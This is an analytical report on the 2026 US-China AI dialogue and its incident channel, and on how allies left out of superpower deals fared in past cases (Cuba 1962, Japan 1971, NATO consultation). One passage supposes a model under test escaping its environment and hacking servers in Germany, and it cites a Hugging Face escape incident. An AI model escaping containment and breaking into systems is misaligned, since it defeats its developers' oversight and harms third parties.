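# How a US-China AI deal could treat the allies left out of it

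## The US-China talks on AI and the countries outside them

In 2026 the United States and China opened direct government talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and they plan a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December. The talks have so far produced a standing dialogue, a promise to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and some loosely worded agreement that humans should stay in control of the technology. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and most of the European Union are not part of the talks, though they rely on the United States for much of their security and several of them supply things the AI industry cannot do without.

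An agreement between only the US and China would be a *bilateral deal* on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two governments have no common definition of frontier AI. Before the autumn talks, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that the negotiators might try to agree on one, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The American government has begun to build its own test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains that, under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide when a system is a "covered frontier model". Foreign governments cannot tell from the published order which models count.

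*Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, and the best one that Chinese firms can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Firms can also rent time on chips in a third country, but on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover such rentals, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A rule about compute that two governments write for each other can therefore quickly affect countries that had no part in writing it.

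Many of those countries are *middle powers*, states such as Japan, Britain, France or South Korea that have economic or technical strength in AI but cannot match the United States or China. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) uses the label "N-2" for much the same group and puts Europe firmly in it.

Trump dislikes the term AI, and his officials now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Elsewhere superintelligence usually means a machine far beyond human ability, so American texts from this autumn can sound more dramatic than they are.

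### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. China sent the Foreign Ministry department that deals with North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. That November in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Writing before September 2026, the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Britain and France, which also have nuclear weapons, were not parties to it, but it did not limit or disadvantage them.

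The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. The Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the channel without an institution behind them that could test a frontier model or had authority over one. The change of president might have ended the channel whoever ran it, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from one case. But the new talks have the same staffing weakness, which affects what allies can expect from them.

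Trump and Xi made a trade deal when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The first Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) concern fentanyl ingredients, export controls on rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) and retaliation against American chip companies. Trump had put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue later grew out of them.

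In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. Chinese officials also announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. American officials issued no matching statement, which the Asia Society reads as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. American reluctance may explain it as well, since Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that slowing would help China catch up.

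### The incident channel

On Sunday, September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that qualify as national security events. He described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He told reporters that he wanted more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Stanciuc, 2026; Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

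Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, the subject Chinese officials have most consistently wanted to reopen. The two sides are discussing the risks of powerful models while the United States keeps its main means of influencing who can build them. For now, the exclusion gives the allies some protection. Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment, so if the controls became part of a deal, the United States and China would be bargaining partly over other countries' industries.

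China was slow to commit itself. Its first account of the New York meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That qualification allows for the earlier talks in Geneva and places the new ones within a trade negotiation.

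Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the channel late on the final night, and the Chinese government confirmed it on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, which suggests that the negotiators settled the wording together. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new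 AI safety* (2026). Neither AI statement connects the AI arrangements to this memorandum.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the same day, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two statements also did not name an office on either side to send and receive the alerts.

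That last gap may be the hardest to fill. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing frontier models, but it cannot regulate anything and its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but it also conducts offensive hacking, which makes it an awkward partner for its Chinese counterparts. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. Bessent's Treasury has influence with the president but little background in AI. According to the Asia Society, China has a similarly scattered set of ministries, security services and technical bodies, with no clearly empowered evaluator. The Asia Society's account calls this the expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who could judge whether an incident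 is serious are mostly not the people who could act on it.

Suppose a model being tested at an American company escapes its environment and breaks into servers in Germany. García Herrero mentions the Hugging Face incident, an escape of this general kind, among the events that made the safety concerns real. If the German break-in passed the threshold, American officials would inform Beijing through the channel, but nothing in the September statements would oblige anyone to inform Berlin. German officials might well hear of it through NATO or intelligence contacts, but that would depend on older arrangements or goodwill.

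On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish the alert channel, as the White House had said in September.

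### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on AI safety, based on an interview that Trump gave to NBC. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, adding that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

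The official Chinese account does not support the headline. The state news agency Xinhua published it as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump wants closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and superintelligence. The two sides agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The report does not mention any guardrails or the incident channel.

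Bessent gave a third version to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first commitment would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. The Chinese report refers to human control over AI in general and does not mention military decisions. A week later neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

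At most, one can safely conclude from Shenzhen that both leaders favour human control in general terms. Trump's remark about guardrails describes a shared attitude, and neither government has published a text specifying what engineers or commanders should do differently. The missing detail matters to allies because American forces train and plan with Japanese, South Korean and European ones, and Bessent's account does not make clear whether the rule would apply to joint operations.

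*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips did not move either, and the new American restrictions had come out only three days before. The two presidents' next chance to meet is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. Trump told Fox News that he expects Xi there in mid-December, according to the Russian report *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (Life.ru, 5 December 2026). Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany belong to the G20 and so have seats in Miami. But as early as July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as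 a setting for the two presidents to meet.

### The governments outside the talks

The main outsiders on the American side are Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and the rest of NATO, all of them treaty allies, and Taiwan, which the United States arms but does not recognise as a state. Several are indispensable to the AI industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American officials have courted such suppliers through a supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, but have also cut foreigners off from leading American models. These governments have therefore already seen that the United States depends on them and that they depend on it.

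China has few formal allies, and its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Russia is its most important partner, and Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). In July, China formed looser partnerships on AI with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, Asia Times reported. Later that month, the Chinese government founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body.

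Stanciuc and Sedensky do not name any allied official at the New York talks or mention any briefing of allied governments beforehand. Such briefings are usually private, so it is unclear whether Tokyo, Seoul or London heard about the alert proposal before the reporters did.

On 16 September, a week before Xi's visit, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, and eight member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. García Herrero argues in an opinion piece that none of this affected the summit. She points out that the European Union's AI Act already provides for model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, which a slowdown would need, but that neither the American nor the Chinese government is willing to use the Act. She fears that the two powers will manage their incidents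 between themselves while Brussels writes rules for products made elsewhere.

Taiwan is the most exposed, because its future is on the agenda of the same meetings. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China. In September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington. Heritage also notes that other officials insist American policy has not changed. By the Chinese account, Xi pressed Trump in Shenzhen to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Nobody has reported a trade of AI terms for Taiwan terms, but the same few people handle both subjects in the same meetings, and an ally who is not there cannot check whether they have made one.

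An alert channel takes nothing from the allies, and if it keeps a runaway cyberattack from turning into a crisis between nuclear powers, they gain along with everyone else. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that it "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". A later, larger deal is more likely to cause the allies trouble. The Asia Society expects any such arrangement to take at least a year or two. It suggests that the easiest technical subject may be AI that could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to third parties, which would include allies. A deal that limits what others may build or buy would call for Tokyo, London or Seoul to accept limits they had not negotiated and might have good reasons to refuse.

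## What it means for an ally to be excluded

None of the allied governments has a seat in the US-China talks, but some could be more excluded than others. Their involvement can be divided into five degrees. An ally is *uninformed* if the negotiators tell it nothing, in which case it may never learn what they agreed. It is *informed after the fact* if it hears once the terms are settled. It is *informed beforehand* if it hears while the terms could still change, which leaves it better placed, though nobody asks for its view. A *consulted* ally gives its view before its protector fixes a position but has no veto. A *represented* ally has a delegate at the table, so it is no longer excluded.

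Whether an ally was told "beforehand" depends on when the negotiators fix the terms, which may be weeks before they announce them. An ally that gets a telephone call an hour before the press conference can only prepare a statement, though governments often describe such a call as prior notice.

Whether a deal binds an ally, whether it harms the ally, and how much the ally knew about it are separate questions. In law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) codified. In practice, a protector can take its own weapons off an ally's territory, or stop selling it something, and the ally has to accept the result. A deal harms an ally if it leaves the ally worse off than no deal would have. If the United States and China agreed not to export a certain class of AI model, South Korea would have no duty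 to do anything but would lose access to the models. If they instead pressed every country to ban AI systems that help people build biological weapons, the ban would bind South Korea but would probably leave it safer. The AI incident channel neither binds nor harms allies.

### Snyder's two fears

Even a harmless deal can worry an ally, because of what it suggests about the next one. The standard account of that worry comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. His *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a tension between two fears, concepts he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. *Abandonment* is the fear that a protector will sacrifice the ally's interests or fail to defend it. *Entrapment* is the fear of being dragged into a partner's conflict over interests one shares only partly or not at all. Steps a state takes to reduce one fear tend to increase the other.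 If a state backs its partner firmly, the partner may take more risks, but if it holds back, the partner may start to doubt the alliance.

Protectors mostly fear entrapment and the allies they protect mostly fear abandonment, but weaker allies can fear both at once. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) studies South Korea during three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme. It argues that weaker states feel both fears more acutely than their protectors because they have little means of preventing or escaping either outcome. In the late 1950s, for example, Japan feared entrapment because the American bases on its soil could draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China.

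A deal between the protector and the adversary reduces an ally's fear of entrapment but increases its fear of abandonment. War becomes less likely, so an ally that hosts bases is less likely to be dragged into one. But the ally also learns that its protector can reach agreements with the adversary, and the protector needs the ally less as the danger recedes. If the talks were secret, the ally cannot check whether the protector gave away something of the ally's. Abandonment can therefore look more likely even after a deal whose terms are good for everyone. *How to Entrap Your Protector* notes that some scholars now think the danger of entrapment is exaggerated. If they are right, the deal brings the ally little relief and mainly adds to its fear of abandonment.

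Snyder expected the problem to be milder when there are only two great powers. Before 1914 there were several, and allies could change sides. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that the tightening ring of alliances frightened Germany, but he could do little to calm it for fear of losing Russia and France. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have that difficulty, because their allies had nowhere else to go. The United States also wanted to contain Soviet power, so it had reason to defend Western Europe whatever the Europeans contributed. On this reasoning, exclusion should be more common in a two-power world but less dangerous. The lower danger depends on the protector still wanting to contain the adversary, which an ally begins to doubt when it finds out about secret talks.

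### Cuba and Turkey, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two powers came close to war. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly ordered the missiles home in return for a vague American promise not to invade the island. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), President John F. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the evening before and agreed that the United States would also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The removal was to take place in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center.

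Fidel Castro learned from the news that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Khrushchev had neither asked nor warned him. Castro lost the missiles and, after further American pressure in November, the Soviet bombers. The settlement called for inspectors in Cuba, but Castro refused to let them in, and Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan spent most of November in Havana trying to mend relations. Castro toured the Soviet Union the next spring, but the two governments kept quarrelling until about 1968, over revolution in Latin America as well as the missiles. Cuba still benefited from the settlement Castro resented, because for the rest of the Cold War later American presidents kept the pledge not to invade.

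Turkey's position was odder. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the understanding on the Turkish bases, which the Americans would carry out within NATO's rules without mentioning any connection with Cuba. Only nine American officials knew, according to the news site Portside, which lists them. In instructions published by the National Security Archive, the State Department then told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to "avoid fallacious comparison" between the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed Italy's Jupiters, but the Americans removed them as well.

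So Turkish officials knew that the missiles would be removed, and they bargained over the replacements. In December they reached a general understanding with the American embassy that linked the removal to F-104 fighter-bombers and Polaris submarines, according to the Wilson Center's *American Embassy Ankara Telegram 708 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1962). The Americans consulted them about the replacements but misled them about the reason for the removal. Khrushchev had publicly proposed the exchange on 27 October, so the Turks had grounds for suspicion, but American officials maintained for years that Robert Kennedy had only told Dobrynin about a removal already planned, as the National Security Archive recounts. Dobrynin disclosed the details in 1989. The scale of exclusion therefore needs a level below "uninformed" for an ally whose protector has told it something false.

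It is harder to say what Turkey lost. The Jupiters burned liquid fuel, took a long time to fire, and were inaccurate and easy to destroy. Seydi (2010), in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that they would have provoked an attack rather than deterred one. Successive Turkish governments had known this and wanted them anyway. They valued the missiles as a sign of standing, and nobody could fire them without Turkey's consent, a control it would not have over a submarine at sea. Turkey may have ended up better off militarily. The damage to trust was small while the secret held, and by the time Dobrynin revealed it, most of the people Kennedy had misled were long out of office.

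### Japan, 1971

For two decades Japan had followed the American policy of isolating communist China, and had lost some trade and votes as a result. Japanese diplomats told a story about a former ambassador, Koichiro Asakai, who had a recurring nightmare that the United States would reverse its China policy without telling Japan. In October 1970 President Richard Nixon told the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that he was not considering any change and would keep Tokyo "fully informed". In early July 1971 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, repeated the assurance in Tokyo. That same week Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was secretly in Beijing arranging a presidential visit.

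Nixon announced the visit on television on 15 July. According to Schaller's *The Nixon 'Shocks' and U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations, 1969-74*, nobody had thought to alert the Japanese until U. Alexis Johnson, the State Department's senior career diplomat, arrived at Nixon's house in California that day and heard the plan. Johnson reached the Japanese ambassador, Nobuhiko Ushiba, only minutes before the speech. "Alex, the Asakai nightmare has happened," Ushiba said. Sato learned of it about three minutes before the speech, as he left a cabinet meeting that had just reaffirmed support for Taiwan. The American ambassador in Tokyo heard the news on the radio.

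Japan was told only after Kissinger had left Beijing on 11 July with the visit agreed, and after two false assurances, although it formally had advance notice. Minoru Kusuda, Sato's chief secretary, recalls in *Remarks by the Honorable Minoru Kusuda* (1996) that the Americans did not even use the hotline that Nixon and Sato had set up in 1969.

The announcement did not bind Japan. It first harmed Sato, whose whole foreign policy rested on working closely with the United States on China. Johnson met Ushiba three days later and recorded their conversation in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. Ushiba accepted the reasons for secrecy, but expected the opposition to argue that American promises to remove nuclear weapons from Okinawa were now worthless too. He predicted a revolt in Sato's party when parliament met in January. He also showed Johnson a letter from Australia's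 prime minister, who had also been caught off guard and wanted to work with Japan on China's seat at the United Nations.

Japan at first stayed loyal. In October Sato reluctantly voted with the United States in a failed attempt to keep a UN seat for Taiwan. Schaller suggests he did so because he needed the Senate to approve the return of Okinawa and hoped for relief on trade. That fits Snyder's picture of an ally with no alternative. Japan's loyalty lasted about a year. Kakuei Tanaka replaced Sato in July 1972 and established diplomatic relations with Beijing in September, more than six years before the United States did.

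Sato met Nixon in California in January 1972, before the trip to China, and told him that the shock "ran much deeper than the president could even imagine". The communiqué from the trip still shocked Sato, partly because the Chinese had included a passage against "Japanese militarism". Japan was less excluded after the meeting, but the text was no better for it.

It is hard to say how long the damage lasted, because in August 1971 Nixon also cut the dollar's link to gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. The surcharge covered more than 90 per cent of Japan's exports to the United States. In surveys that Kusuda cites, the share of Japanese who liked the United States fell from 33 per cent in 1970 to 18 per cent in 1973. Some of that fall must be due to the economic measures and some to the Vietnam war. According to *America's Alliances After Trump* (2021), the administration was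 also preparing to withdraw 17,000 service members from Japan and 20,000 from South Korea. The book treats the China opening and the later fall of Saigon as the events that made Asian leaders rethink their reliance on the United States. The security treaty between the United States and Japan remained in force throughout.

Allies today can respond as Tanaka did. In early 2026 the leaders of South Korea, Canada, Britain and Germany each made commercial or political agreements with Beijing, which Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) links to American tariffs and threats to NATO. The AI dialogue had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused them.

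### Britain and the rest of NATO, 1972–73

In May 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. The offer was awkward for NATO, which relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe. Kissinger did not want to accept it or to rebuff Brezhnev, so he asked the British for help.

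On 10 August 1972 Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat, spent the day at the White House. According to his record, published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger was dissatisfied with two drafts by his own staff and wanted to write a third with his visitors. Brimelow worked on it with Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt, then discussed the result with Kissinger that afternoon. No American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposal, and Kissinger had consulted no other NATO government. He thought it unwise to approach NATO until there was a prospect of a text that would not hurt the alliance.

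Brimelow thought it would be better to drop the matter, because any text the Soviet government would accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent. He expected Nixon and Kissinger to go ahead regardless, so the problem for Britain was "how to avert or minimize the potential damage to NATO". His main contribution was language affirming America's existing treaty commitments. The British could shape the agreement's wording but had no say in whether there would be one. Their position was complicated because another official on the same trip, P. D. Nairne, was discussing American help with Britain's own nuclear missiles.

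Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. By then it had become a promise to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war and to hold urgent consultations if one threatened. Article VI preserved each side's obligations to its allies, which Brimelow had pressed for. Article V allowed each side to inform allied governments about the consultations but did not require it to. The AI incident channel also does not require either side to inform its allies.

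Most NATO allies saw the text too late to comment on its wording, though they knew something of the motive behind it. NATO governments had been hearing for some time about the risk of a Soviet nuclear attack on China. *The Real Question*, a journalist's account from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes how Kissinger reportedly told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, on 9 May that Brezhnev had warned he could not "remain indifferent" to China much longer.

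The agreement placed no duty on the allies, and it is hard to identify anything concrete they lost, but it weakened their confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Five days after the signing, *Telegram by Ambassador Pignatti to Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1973) reported Italian concerns about the two-power focus of American policy and about NATO's strategy, and raised the question of an autonomous European defence. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, attacked the agreement publicly. Relations worsened that October, when the United States put its forces on nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war without consulting the allies. In June 1974 NATO's council adopted a declaration in Ottawa that promised frank and timely consultation, and the heads of government signed it in Brussels a week later, so the open quarrel lasted about a year. The October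 alert probably did more than the agreement to prolong the quarrel.

### Does exclusion harm allies?

The claim that exclusion harms an ally rests on several premises. The deal must affect the ally's interests, which is true by definition of an excluded ally. The negotiators must give less weight to interests that nobody at the table represents, and the terms must therefore be worse for the ally than if the negotiators had heard it. It must also have been possible to hear the ally without losing the deal, since otherwise the alternative was no deal.

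There is good evidence that absent allies get less weight. The State Department's Office of the Historian writes in its *Preface* to the documents on Japan that Nixon's administration "showed a willingness to take allies for granted" as it courted adversaries. According to a prosecutor who heard Nixon testify in 1975, Nixon recalled telling the Chinese that if they stopped the United States from protecting Japan, "we would let them go nuclear". If the recollection is accurate, Nixon threatened China with a Japanese nuclear weapon that Sato had refused to build. But protectors also have their own reasons to look after an ally. On the same visit to Beijing that produced the offending communiqué, Nixon defended the US-Japan security treaty at length, and that summer the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, dropped China's objection to it, a concession no Japanese government could have obtained.

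It is much less clear whether the excluded allies got worse terms. Cuba got a US promise not to invade, and Turkey exchanged a vulnerable missile for a better deterrent. Kusuda, who watched Sato's government collapse, concluded that the shock had liberated Japanese diplomacy by making the American alliance compatible with relations with China. He was speaking 25 years later to a friendly audience in Washington, so he was probably being somewhat polite, but the dates are consistent with his view. Sato and Takeo Fukuda, the successor he favoured, clearly lost. Harm to a government matters, and it weakens the politicians who have tied themselves most closely to the protector, but it is not the same as harm to the country.

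The best defence of exclusion is that some deals depended on it. The American ambassador in Ankara warned on 26 October 1962 that the Turks would object to giving up the Jupiters and would demand substantial arms in exchange. Kennedy had no time to negotiate this. On the night of 26 October, Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded. Giving him a veto would have endangered everyone, including Cubans. The defence is weaker in Japan's case. Ushiba agreed that a Japanese prime minister could not have kept such a secret from his party and cabinet, but Kusuda thinks the fear of leaks was "just an excuse". He argues that Nixon could have sent an emissary to Sato alone, and avoided doing so because he did not want to hear Japanese objections. Secrecy hardly justifies exclusion in the 1973 case, because more than ten months passed between Brimelow's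 day at the White House and the signing, and Britain, the ally Kissinger did consult, kept the secret and improved the text.

Urgency can excuse leaving allies uninformed for a few days, but much less easily for a year. The United States may have to warn Beijing within hours about an AI model that has escaped its developers, and nobody could reasonably demand that every ally see the warning first. A larger deal, which the Asia Society expects to take at least a year or two, would leave ample time to consult them.

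## Consultation

Consulting an ally means asking for its view before fixing a position, though officials use the word more loosely. It is the least a protector can do for an excluded ally beyond keeping it informed. An American envoy who tells Tokyo on Monday what he will propose to Beijing on Tuesday has only notified Japan, however long the briefing lasts. An ally that helps write the text is drafting jointly, as Britain did in 1972 when Sir Thomas Brimelow worked on a text with Kissinger's staff. Neither consultation nor joint drafting gives the ally a veto, which is the power to stop the deal by withholding consent.

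Consultation differs from notification in that the ally's answer could still change the decision. Both produce meetings and a communiqué about close contact, so usually only the archives can show which took place. The best evidence therefore comes from the Cold War, particularly from NATO, whose members set up several committees for consultation.

### NATO's committees

By 1958 the United States had set aside more than 3,500 nuclear weapons for NATO's commanders, and the European allies that had none of their own wanted a say in their use. For some years American officials offered to share the weapons themselves, most ambitiously through a fleet of missile ships with multinational crews. *NATO's Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Nuti, 2021) recounts that President Lyndon Johnson's administration gave up this sharing plan in 1965 because the Soviet Union would not accept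 it alongside a non-proliferation treaty. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, offered consultation instead. In May 1965 he proposed a special committee of defence ministers to give the allies a larger part in nuclear policy, according to the commemorative volume *NATO's Nuclear Planning Group*.

Some allies thought a planning group was a poor substitute for shared weapons and said they would accept one only in addition to them. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a State Department paper, examined whether any such body could satisfy these allies. The early meetings were not encouraging. An American official described the written briefings as "descriptive rather than analytical", according to a record published by the State Department. Soviet diplomats also objected that a West German voice in nuclear planning amounted to access to the weapons. American negotiators eventually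 persuaded them, and worded the treaty and the committee's remit to be compatible.

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, and the group first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, only seven members sat on it at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other countries took one-year turns in the remaining three. France has never joined. At the first meeting, McNamara led a discussion of the alliance's long-range nuclear forces and missile defence, and the ministers reviewed changes in the Soviet threat and NATO's plans for meeting it, according to the communiqué (NATO, 1967). The ministers included Ahmet Topaloglu of Turkey, and McNamara was among the few Americans who knew why the Jupiter missiles had left that country.

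The group decides by consensus, so any member can block what NATO adopts, but not what an American president offers another government. In 1977 the allies added the High Level Group, where policy directors from the allied capitals meet under an American chair and advise the ministers on weapons and plans. The new group grew out of worry about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had warned in a speech that year that American-Soviet agreements on long-range weapons would leave Europe exposed to the missile.

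The High Level Group considered which new American missiles NATO should deploy in reply. In 1979 the allies set up a separate Special Group to work out what to offer the Soviet Union in arms control. Some allies thought new missiles were inevitable and saw arms control only as a way to make them acceptable to voters, while others hoped a deal would make the missiles unnecessary. NATO also stopped rotating seats on the Nuclear Planning Group that year, and every member except France has had a seat since.

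Once talks with the Soviet Union were expected, the Special Consultative Group, chaired by a senior State Department official, took over the Special Group's work and followed the negotiations. Canadian diplomats described its routine in February 1986 in cables that the Wilson Center published as *Alliance Problems Over INF* (1986). American officials briefed the allies on the state of the talks, heard their views, and showed them each new negotiating position right before presenting it to the Soviets, a step that counts as notification under the definition above.

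The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, gives the group much more credit, saying the United States and its allies first agreed the principles of the eventual treaty there. But it was defending the treaty against Trump's plan to leave it, and may have made the consultation sound better than it was. The group could also consult some allies and only notify others. Canada was outside the inner circle, while West Germany, Britain and Italy kept representatives in a permanent consultative group in Geneva, where the talks took place, according to Zadra's *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (1989).

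The allies' influence also depended on the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed their signatures, and Nuti describes three changes they obtained. Western Europe's atomic agency, Euratom, could negotiate inspections on its members' behalf. The nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament moved from the preamble into the main text. And the treaty would run for 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it, although the superpowers had wanted it to be permanent. The allies could not stop the treaty, which the West German and Italian governments at first saw as almost a betrayal.

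In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over their own long-range weapons and did not need their allies to sign. Kissinger wrote that consultation should be "genuine, not pro forma", but Nixon told his National Security Council that it "should be therapy". In May 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin reached the main breakthrough in private, without telling the allies or even the American delegation. The allies did get something, because American negotiators refused to include American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, even when this put the talks at risk in December 1970. Nuti thinks allied requests were always in the background, but that it is hard to say how far they shaped the American position.

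### From two tracks to an interim offer

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers took the *dual-track decision*. The United States would deploy 572 new missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany would take 204 of them, including all 108 of the fast Pershing II ballistic missiles. The rest were cruise missiles, of which Britain would take 160, Italy 112, and Belgium and the Netherlands 48 each. The allies shaped this decision more than any other in this story. The missiles could not be deployed without governments willing to host them, and those governments needed the offer of talks to defend the deployment at home.

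The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Twelve days earlier President Ronald Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of the same kind. Schmidt's government had lobbied for the idea all year, as had the Pentagon's leading sceptics of arms control, Caspar Weinberger and Richard Perle, who expected Moscow to refuse. British officials wanted a looser version that left room for a compromise above zero, and thought Reagan had chosen it. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, learned of his actual decision too late to reverse it, according to Oliver Barton's chapter in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021).

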